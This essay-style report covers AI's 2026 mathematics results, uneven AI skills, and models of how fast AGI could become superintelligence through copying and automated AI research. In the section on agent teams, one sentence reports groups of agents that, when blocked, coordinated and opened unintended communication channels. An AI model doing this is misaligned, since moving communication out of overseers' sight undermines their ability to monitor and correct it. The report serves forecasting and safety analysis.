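### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics lies somewhere between chess and professional work. A proof can contain new ideas, and experts may need months to judge them, but a computer can check the logic. In 2026 AI went from catching up with mathematicians to solving problems they had not solved.

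AI has caught up quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems to which Epoch AI has the answers. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set too easy to be of further use. The corrections make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but a rise this large in fourteen months resembles the history of image classification more than that of chess.

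Someone already knew the answers to those problems, so a perfect score could not show that AI had gone beyond people. Epoch AI therefore turned to the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. All 68 were still open in August 2026.

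An AI has to submit its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A separate program checks every step and confirms that the AI has proved exactly the statement it received, which rules out the trick from the simulated conference. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, in which five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

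By 29 October the number had risen to 17, according to the results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions from outside Epoch AI, whether or not AI helped produce them. Many came at once from OpenAI, which published more than 700 mathematical proofs that month.

Many of the manuscripts in that collection come with Lean proofs, which a computer can check. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reports that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors. In February, OpenAI had published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, OpenAI thought that at least five attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned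 out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

Lean removes most of this doubt, but a Lean proof can be much longer than the original. When an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures in May, its argument took up 18 pages. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up an existing theorem from scratch. Lean also confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that this statement means the same as the original problem. thezvi makes this point about an earlier set of OpenAI results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

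The most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly could reach infinite speed, and the answer carries a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it can, along with a Lean version. The proof came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof for the forced problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published proof is narrower than the announcement suggested, and that OpenAI will not claim the prize. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* nevertheless says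 the puzzle "now appears solved".

It is harder to say how original the work is. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced progress on ten long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a restated old one. So the results don't rule out the abstraction barrier, because an AI could solve all 68 conjectures by combining human ideas faster and more patiently than any human has.

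Whether the solutions used new concepts may not matter much for the question of a plateau, though. Mathematicians had failed for years to solve these problems, so a machine that solves them has gone beyond what people had managed. The success rate is lower than the headlines suggest. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI has not said how many problems its models failed to solve before it announced the ten. Three quarters of Bloom's list was still open at the end of October.

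Chess, Go and now mathematics are evidence against a general law that AI pauses at the human level, because it didn't pause there in any of them. Chess is also evidence against a law that AI always moves through the human range quickly, because that took half a century. The fast and slow cases don't divide neatly by how hard people find the task either, since AI labelled pictures of dogs as well as an expert only after it had beaten the world chess champion.

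How easily a computer can check the work may be a better guide to AI progress. TechSpot notes that proofs and programs suit AI training because each attempt clearly passes or fails, and that the method is harder to apply to creative work and ethical questions, where correctness is less clear. A superintelligence would also have to excel at work like running a hospital or negotiating a treaty, and it may take years to find out whether a treaty was a good one.

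## Why the first AGI would already be superhuman in part

In 2026, AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years, yet it fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee. If AI's abilities stay this uneven, its strongest skills will be far beyond human level by the time its weakest reach it. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

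How long an AGI needs to become superintelligent depends on the things it is worst at. So even if the first AGI is already superhuman at most things, that doesn't prove AGI and superintelligence will arrive together.

### The weakest skill sets the date

Suppose that general ability consists of only three skills: mathematics, writing and planning. For each skill, an AI passes a human bar on one date and a higher, superhuman bar on a later date. It becomes an AGI when it has passed all three human bars and a superintelligence when it has passed all three superhuman bars, so

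AGI date = latest of the human-bar dates

superintelligence date = latest of the superhuman-bar dates

The table gives two invented cases.

| Skill | Slow case: human bar | Slow case: superhuman bar | Fast case: human bar | Fast case: superhuman bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2024 | 2026 | 2024 | 2028 |
| Writing | 2025 | 2028 | 2025 | 2029 |
| Planning | 2030 | 2034 | 2030 | 2031 |
| All three | 2030 | 2034 | 2030 | 2031 |

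In both cases, AGI arrives in 2030, already superhuman at mathematics and writing, and the average skill takes three years to get from the human bar to the superhuman one. But the gap between AGI and superintelligence is four years in the slow case and one year in the fast case, because it depends only on planning.

The interval between AGI and superintelligence is at least as long as the last skill to reach human level takes to become superhuman, however far ahead the other skills are. It can be longer, because a different skill may be the last to become superhuman. If the AI in the fast case did not become superhuman at mathematics until 2035, the interval would be five years, even though planning took only one year to go from human level to superhuman.

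The interval also grows under the definitions used by Genewein and colleagues, in which AGI matches people on most tasks and superintelligence surpasses them on virtually all. If two of the three skills were enough for AGI, it would arrive in 2025, and the interval would be nine years in the slow case and six in the fast one.

The model's main weakness is that it treats the skills as independent. An AI that is bad at counting shapes but excellent at programming could write a program to count them. It could also use its strong skills to research how to improve its weak ones, which would bring the later dates forward. Being superhuman at most skills shortens the interval only if those skills help with the rest.

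### How uneven AI was in 2026

Some of AI models' weakest skills are ones that people hardly notice having. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results on ActiveVision, a test with five problems in each of 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 did best of six leading models, with nine correct answers out of 85, or 10.6%, and it scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5, which had taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index a month earlier, solved three problems. None of the six models counted the loops in any tangle correctly, while the three people got every one right. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, so the figures may already be out of date, but they show that a model can lead the field overall and still be far worse than people at a particular skill.

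Different companies' models seem to have similar weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. The strongest included knowledge of facts and concepts, language, and social understanding. The weakest included planning actions, working out how to reach a goal, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight, which babies learn in their first year or two). Some systems scored higher than others overall, but their profiles had broadly the same shape. If that continues, a weak skill will delay the whole industry, because no company will have a model that is good at it.

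AI can also be uneven within a single skill, outperforming people when both have little time and falling behind when both have more. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. When AI agents and human experts each had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. When each had 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. These results appeared in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, and agents have since become much better at long tasks, so people probably now need more time to pull ahead.

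The same paper cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. That doesn't matter for definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive work. Under AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, physical work could easily be the last skill to reach human level.

An average can hide such failures from people who rely on an AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a system can answer one question correctly and then confidently answer another wrong, even though the two look almost the same. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. So "planning" in the model above is thousands of smaller skills, each with its own dates, and an AI could pass the human bar for planning on average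 years before it did so for every kind of plan.

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether AI is uneven by nature or only looks uneven because we compare it with people. People would look uneven too if we compared them with a pocket calculator, since they recognise a friend's face instantly but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. The answer doesn't affect the length of the interval between AGI and superintelligence, because both milestones compare AI with people.

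### Speed, memory, copying and shared learning

Some of AI's advantages come from being software, so even an AGI that reasoned no better than the median person would have them from the start. Genewein and colleagues list several, all of which grow as computers improve.

An AI can read several books in seconds, and faster hardware can make it think faster. At 100 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under four days. Today's models have memorised large parts of the internet, and an AI can hold far more in its working memory than a person can. It can also move to a better computer.

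An AGI's most important advantage over people may be that it can be copied. Training a new surgeon takes more than a decade, but a developer can copy a trained AI along with everything it has learned. The developer can also pause the copies when there is no work and restart them later.

The copies can also share what they learn. If 1,000 copies each spent a day on a different kind of tax return and then pooled their experience, every copy could have nearly three years of practice by the evening. Identical copies could also combine the changes that learning makes to their neural networks. This advantage is partly theoretical so far. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that current models tend to forget earlier skills when developers train them on one skill after another. Genewein and colleagues add that watching a recording of someone else's actions isn't always enough to learn how to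 act.

None of these advantages directly repairs a weak skill. A thousand copies of GPT-5.5 would have the same trouble with tangled loops as one.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

Whether speed and numbers could amount to superintelligence depends on the kind of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three forms he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it improves as more are added or they are better organised. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all.

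A 1999 chess game illustrates the difference between collective and quality superintelligence. More than 50,000 people played against Garry Kasparov over the internet, voting on each move with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won. The crowd vastly outnumbered him and had a day for each move, but choosing a good chess move is hard to divide among so many people.

An AGI that ran at 100 times human speed would count as a speed superintelligence from the start. A million copies at human speed are a more doubtful case. Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every existing system across many very general domains, and those systems include large organisations such as Walmart, which employs about two million people. A million copies that cooperated only as well as Walmart's staff would hardly meet that standard.

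### DeepMind's case for many copies

Genewein and colleagues suppose that AI models stop improving as soon as they reach the level of AGI. They also suppose that the first AGI is so expensive that its developers can run only 1,000 copies. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the developers could run

1,000 × 10⁵ = 100 million copies

five years later, or a million copies at 100 times the speed. The researchers ask whether that would be a superintelligence, and if not, whether another five or ten years of growth would produce one. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast AGIs would not be a step change, even if every one of them was only human-level.

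The main analogy is with human organisations. A research institute can solve problems that no single scientist can, because its members divide the work and specialise. Copies of an AGI could do the same, perhaps better. In a large company, information passes through layers of managers because nobody can talk to everyone. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers.

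AGIs would also be easier to specialise than people. A developer could train one copy of an AGI in physics and then duplicate it, whereas 100,000 people would each have to study for years. But this helps only if that copy can become a good physicist, and it might not be able to if AGI means the level of the median person.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that large enough groups of AGIs would probably be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense". They consider it an open question whether this would hold for most tasks or only for a fairly narrow set.

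### Work that copies cannot divide

More copies don't speed up steps that have to happen one after another. Suppose a project takes 10,000 experts ten years. They spend one year on thinking that must happen in order, because each idea depends on the one before, and another year waiting for experiments, such as seeing whether treated mice develop tumours. They spend the other eight years on work they can divide perfectly, which adds up to 80,000 years of expert work. The table shows how long the project would take copies of an expert-level AGI.

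| Who does the work | Thinking in order | Divisible work | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human experts | 1 year | 8 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| 100,000 copies at human speed | 1 year | 0.8 years | 1 year | 2.8 years |
| 1 million copies at human speed | 1 year | 0.08 years | 1 year | About 2.1 years |
| 1 million copies at 10 times human speed | 0.1 years | 0.008 years | 1 year | About 1.1 years |

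Going from 100,000 copies to a million saves less than nine months, and making the copies ten times faster saves almost another year. After that, only quicker experiments would help much. Even a million fast copies would take slightly longer than Genewein and colleagues' time limit for a superintelligence, which is about a year for this project. But they would finish a project in pure mathematics, which needs no experiments, in less than six weeks.

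Some problems grow so quickly that even dividing them perfectly among many copies of an AGI achieves little. For a planner checking every possible combination of items, each extra item doubles the number of combinations. A million copies could handle only about 20 more items than one copy in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million. People usually solve such problems by finding a shortcut, and a million copies are useful only if one of them finds it.

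### Copies that make the same mistakes

Asking several people for an opinion helps because their errors partly cancel out. Copies of one model have learned from the same data, so they tend to make the same errors. If N copies each estimate something, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average of their answers is only as accurate as the average of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent estimates and 100 copies about nine. A million copies are worth just under ten.

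*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to measure this in practice. It is named after Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group gets bigger. Earlier papers disagreed about whether a team of ten AI agents did better than a smaller one, and they had no common scale for comparing results. The paper therefore fits a curve to a small trial and uses it to estimate how many agents in a larger team would contribute independent evidence. More agents keep adding evidence if β, a number in the curve's formula, is greater than zero, but if β is about zero, the team has a hard ceiling, like the ceiling of ten in the example above.

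Combining different models is one possible remedy. The six models in the ActiveVision test mostly solved different problems, so a system that combined them and could pick out the correct answers would have scored higher than any single model. It would still have scored zero on the tangled loops.

Shared errors also matter less when something can check the answers. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, only one of a million copies needs to find a correct one, and the failed attempts cost only money. This is another reason to expect groups of AGIs to become superhuman at mathematics sooner than at running hospitals.

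### What experiments with groups of agents have found

A group of N agents has N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. That is 45 pairs for ten agents and about 500 billion for a million. Organisations avoid most of these links by using hierarchies. If every manager had ten subordinates, a million workers would need about 111,000 managers in six layers and only about 1.1 million links. But in a hierarchy, messages take longer to arrive and may change on the way.

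Researchers have begun to measure how coordination limits teams of today's models. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams from a single model, so that only the number of agents varied. The agents worked one after another, each passing its results to the next. Each added agent tended to help less than the one before, and performance could fall. Li and Gu attributed the decline to the effort of coordination, because the growing amount of text that later agents had to read could not fully explain it. They saw a similar pattern when the agents held structured debates.

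*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Teamwork helped less when a single agent was already good at a task, and it seemed to add overhead on tasks that involved many software tools. Errors spread more easily in teams without a central agent to check the work.

The finding about good single agents may partly result from the tests' maximum score. If one agent already scores 90%, even a perfect team can add only ten points. The finding may therefore be weaker evidence against teams of AGIs, which would be good at almost everything, than it seems. A superintelligence has to solve problems on which a single AGI scores close to zero, where a team would have much more room to improve.

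Better organisation can recover some of the losses. Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines what happens as a team of agents grows, and suggests that limiting who communicates with whom lets a larger team keep the benefits of working in parallel. Agents may also organise themselves. Genewein and colleagues describe recent incidents in which groups of agents that could not reach their goals by ordinary means began to coordinate, and in some cases opened unintended communication channels.

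All these teams were made up of models below the level of AGI, and the success of a team of ten is little evidence of how a team of a million would perform. The experiments do show that a team's ability is not simply one agent's ability multiplied by the number of copies.

### When more computers would be enough

The interval between AGI and superintelligence shrinks to the time needed to add computers if three conditions hold: the AGI already performs like an expert at every skill that matters, a group of copies counts as one system, and the work can be divided well among the copies. About 100,000 copies running at human speed would then meet the low end of Genewein and colleagues' standard.

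How long it takes to reach 100,000 copies depends on how many the developer can afford at first. If one copy cost $100 an hour to run, 100,000 copies working 2,000 hours a year would cost $20 billion, which a large technology company could pay. At $10,000 an hour, they would cost $2 trillion. The table shows the wait at three rates of growth. The lowest is roughly what Genewein and colleagues expect if spending on hardware stops rising. The highest is Forethought's estimate, which they cite, of how quickly the number of AIs could grow.

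| Copies at first | Growth of 4 times a year | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 25 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 years | 4 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3.3 years | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 100,000 | None | None | None |

Genewein and colleagues think a company could also run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. If it could already run 5,000 copies of an expert-level AGI, it might reach 100,000 the same day.

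If superintelligence only means human-level thought at much greater speed, the wait could be just as short. But these copies could not meet many other definitions. Genewein and colleagues require superhuman ability at virtually all tasks, presumably including some that can hardly be split among copies, like choosing a chess move. Morris and colleagues' top level requires an AI to outperform every individual person, including whoever is best at such a task. A quality superintelligence has to do things that no number of ordinary experts could do, so its developers would need a better model, not just more computers.

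If an AGI is at the level of the median person, its developer must wait for its skills to improve in addition to waiting for computers. In the slow case of the three-skill model, a developer could buy a million computers in 2030 and still have an AI that planned no better than an ordinary person.

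## Whether AI research done by AI shortens the interval

An AGI that plans no better than an ordinary person may not keep that weakness for long if AI can do the research that fixes it. This has been the main reason to expect a very short interval between AGI and superintelligence since Good's 1965 argument. The reasoning holds only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

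### How the loop works

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The loop they describe works like this:

1. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
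2. The research produces better software, which makes AI cheaper to run or able to do more.
3. The company puts the better AI to work on research, so the same computers now supply more research than before.
4. The larger AI workforce produces the next improvement.

A company can use better software in its research almost at once, but it can't use a better chip until factories produce it. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion driven by software alone, with a roughly fixed stock of computers.

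Engineers have long used this kind of feedback, designing better computers with the computers they have, but AI may do a larger share of the work. If AI becomes twice as fast, a project takes 5% less time when AI does a tenth of the work and 50% less when it does all of it.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an AI workforce could be. They put the amount of text that OpenAI's computers can generate at about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On research tasks lasting up to eight hours, AI models produced an average of 500,000 tokens, so the computers could do the daily work of

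10 trillion ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

With a tenfold error in either direction, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. But the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, and OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers to put all this capacity into research.

### The growth model and its condition

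Most models of the loop use an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then

rate of improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the basic productivity of research. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work.

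The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a 1% improvement always takes the same effort. If β is 1, it takes twice the effort once the software is twice as good (assuming λ is 1). AI companies have already used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicate pages from their training text.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to

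A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the additional researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling of A takes less time than the last. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β. If r is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Even full automation of AI research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

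### Twenty doublings at three speeds

In the earlier time horizon example, about 20 doublings separated an AGI that could do a month's work from a superintelligence that could do the work of 10,000 experts over ten years. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The table shows how long the interval lasts if later doublings also take four months, if each is 20% shorter than the one before, or if each is 10% longer. It also includes two smaller gaps.

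| Doublings from AGI to superintelligence | Constant | Each 20% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 months | 13 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 18 months | 5.3 years |
| 20 | 80 months | 20 months | 19 years |

When superintelligence is five doublings away, the three cases differ by less than a year. When it is 20 doublings away, the interval ranges from 20 months to 19 years. The loop therefore matters most if superintelligence is a long way above AGI.

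The shrinking doublings add up to 20 months at most, however many there are, because the later ones take almost no time. This is the same pattern as the hyperbolic growth described earlier, and it has the same weakness. An AI company would have to do a great deal of work in less than two days to complete the twentieth doubling on schedule.

A fairly small difference in r separates the last two columns. If β is 1, each doubling is 20% shorter than the one before when r is about 1.32, and 10% longer when r is about 0.86.

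Nineteen years is probably an overestimate even if r is that low, because the model holds the number of computers fixed and companies would presumably keep buying more. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones could also speed up research all at once, which could make the interval short even without a self-sustaining explosion. If automation made AI progress ten times as fast on the day it happened, the first doubling would take 12 days instead of four months. Even if each later doubling took 10% longer than the one before, all 20 would take about 23 months, nearly as fast as the accelerating case.

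The interval also depends on when the loop starts. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Suppose the doublings start to shrink by 20% each when AI is still five doublings below AGI. The first doubling after AGI then takes 1.3 months, and the interval is about six and a half months instead of 20. AGI would also arrive sooner. A more demanding definition of AGI therefore leaves more time for the loop to start before AGI, which is another reason to expect superintelligence soon afterwards.

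### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion by assuming that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that research has diminishing returns. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so a more capable AI may also face harder problems. In the growth model, β represents this effect, and the dispute is about whether r is above or below 1.

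Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the record of AI research suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Researchers can estimate r by comparing how quickly algorithms have improved with how quickly research effort has grown. If effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, r is 1. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, r is about 1.6.

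Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include both 0.86 and 1.32, so the evidence from those areas is consistent with a gap of either 19 years or 20 months between AGI and superintelligence.

Using averages of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation if nothing else got in the way. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so each doubling takes

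2^(−0.39) ≈ 76%

as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The value of λ is odd, however, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas in Jones's model, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take about 82% as long as the last, and progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. That is still quick, but the speed of the explosion depends on λ as well as r.

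Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true value of r could be higher or lower than estimated. The estimates come from years in which companies were also using far more computing power, and some new algorithms are much more useful in large training runs. Some of the gains attributed to research may therefore have depended on the added computing power, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the authors of published papers, which is a rough measure when companies keep much of their work secret.

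Nobody expects r to stay above 1 forever, since computers have physical limits, but it only has to stay there long enough for AI to advance from AGI to superintelligence.

### More researchers or better ones

The model treats a million ordinary researchers as interchangeable with a smaller number of excellent ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

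*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes a related criticism of models in which A stands for efficiency. It argues that these models describe a "labour explosion", because the AI researchers in them become more numerous but not more intelligent.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power produces on the tasks AI can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks with no additional AI researchers. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

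The limit from human tasks has a simple formula. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, then even with unlimited computing power, total research can't exceed the amount that the human researchers would produce alone multiplied by

(1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. The limit is about 6 times human research if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. Automating the last few tasks that people still do can therefore raise the limit more than automating the first half.

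The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the path from an "automated coder" to superintelligence into stages. An automated coder could replace a company's programmers, but the company would still need people to choose what to investigate. At a later stage, AI can make those choices too and do the research without people. Under Tadepalli's formula, the automated coder alone could speed up research considerably without starting an explosion.

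Tadepalli estimates the returns to research separately for efficiency and capability, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion to occur. The estimate for capability, based on METR's time horizons and data on how long research tasks take people, is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that sampled each input from its uncertainty range, an explosion occurred 49% of the time.

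The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so better data on it could change the result more than anything else Tadepalli considers.

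Tadepalli counts only the computers that run AI researchers, not the ones those researchers need for experiments and for training new models. If computers for that work are in short supply, an explosion could fail to happen even when both conditions hold, so the 49% is not the chance of an explosion in the real world.

### Computers for experiments

AI researchers need to test their ideas, and the tests can take a lot of computing power. If a company had a million times as many researchers but no more computers for experiments, how much faster its research went would depend on how easily thinking could replace testing.

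Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input to research, such as thinking, can replace another, such as experiments. In a simple version of the formula, the two are equally important at the start. If AI then increased the amount of thinking a millionfold while the number of experiments stayed the same, an elasticity of 2 would make research about 250,000 times as productive. An elasticity of 0.5 would only double its productivity, because researchers would have far more ideas than they could test.

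*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing became 1% cheaper relative to wages, these companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. This suggests an elasticity of 2.58, at which thinking could replace experiments fairly easily and a shortage of computing would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

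But an experiment on a small model may not show what will work on a large one, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

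The study rests on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This holds the number of large experiments constant, which is awkward in a study of how companies adjust that number. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research. A wrong ratio would matter little if it never changed, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

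Researchers may get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If they could test an idea at a thousandth of the usual size, they could run 1,000 times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, such a one-off gain does not change whether an intelligence explosion can happen. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues consider better methods plausible but the evidence on computing mixed.

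The shortage of new human-written text could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues think the shortage affects AI research less than fields like biology, because an AI can change a program, run it and learn from the result.

### Training runs and chip factories

Even a company with plenty of researchers and computers has to wait for a new model to finish training, which can take three months or more. In the example where each doubling takes less time than the last, 20 doublings took about 20 months. They would take 29 months if no doubling could take less than one month, and about five years if none could take less than three months.

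The delay may be less restrictive than this suggests, because one new model can be many times better than the last. Ord distinguishes the doubling time from what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to go around the loop once. A company with a fixed generation time can still shorten its doubling time by making a larger improvement with each generation.

One of Ord's examples starts with an AI of capability A, whose successor has capability A + A². Starting from 1, the first five generations reach

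2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million

If each generation takes three months, AI capability doubles more than 21 times in 15 months, even though training runs get no shorter. The last generation would have to multiply capability by about 1,800, which is a lot for one round of research.

Ord proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it very unlikely that companies could shorten it without limit, so he expects any super-exponential growth to stop short of a mathematical singularity. This need not make the interval to superintelligence much longer, because superintelligence requires only finite capability. In the example, growth that would take less than three months on a smooth curve takes 15 months with the delay.

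Companies may also be able to shorten the generations. Eth and Davidson point to workarounds for long training runs and expensive experiments. A company can improve a model after its main training run instead of starting again, and it can use more efficient methods to train the next model to the same level in less time. Chan and colleagues agree that these methods exist but say it is unclear how much they can help.

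If software alone can't sustain the loop, AI could still help to design chips, build factories and earn the money to pay for them. Companies would spend the revenue from more capable AI on more computers, which would train better AI. This wider loop, which Cunningham and colleagues include in their model, is slower because chips take years to get from a design to a working data centre. Chan and colleagues report that in a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and others, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

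Much of the disagreement about the interval is about which of these loops is enough. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra describes a "fast takeoff" view in which AI research on software leads to vastly superhuman AI within months. On the "slow takeoff" view, the loop also needs robots and factories to automate the physical work of producing AI. That would make the process more gradual, and people outside the AI companies would see signs of it in the physical world earlier. Even this slower loop would take the world from automated science to unrecognisable technology within years.

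### How much research AI did in 2026

AI companies have published more about automation in 2026 than in earlier years, though each reports different things. Anthropic, as cited by Chan and colleagues, reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

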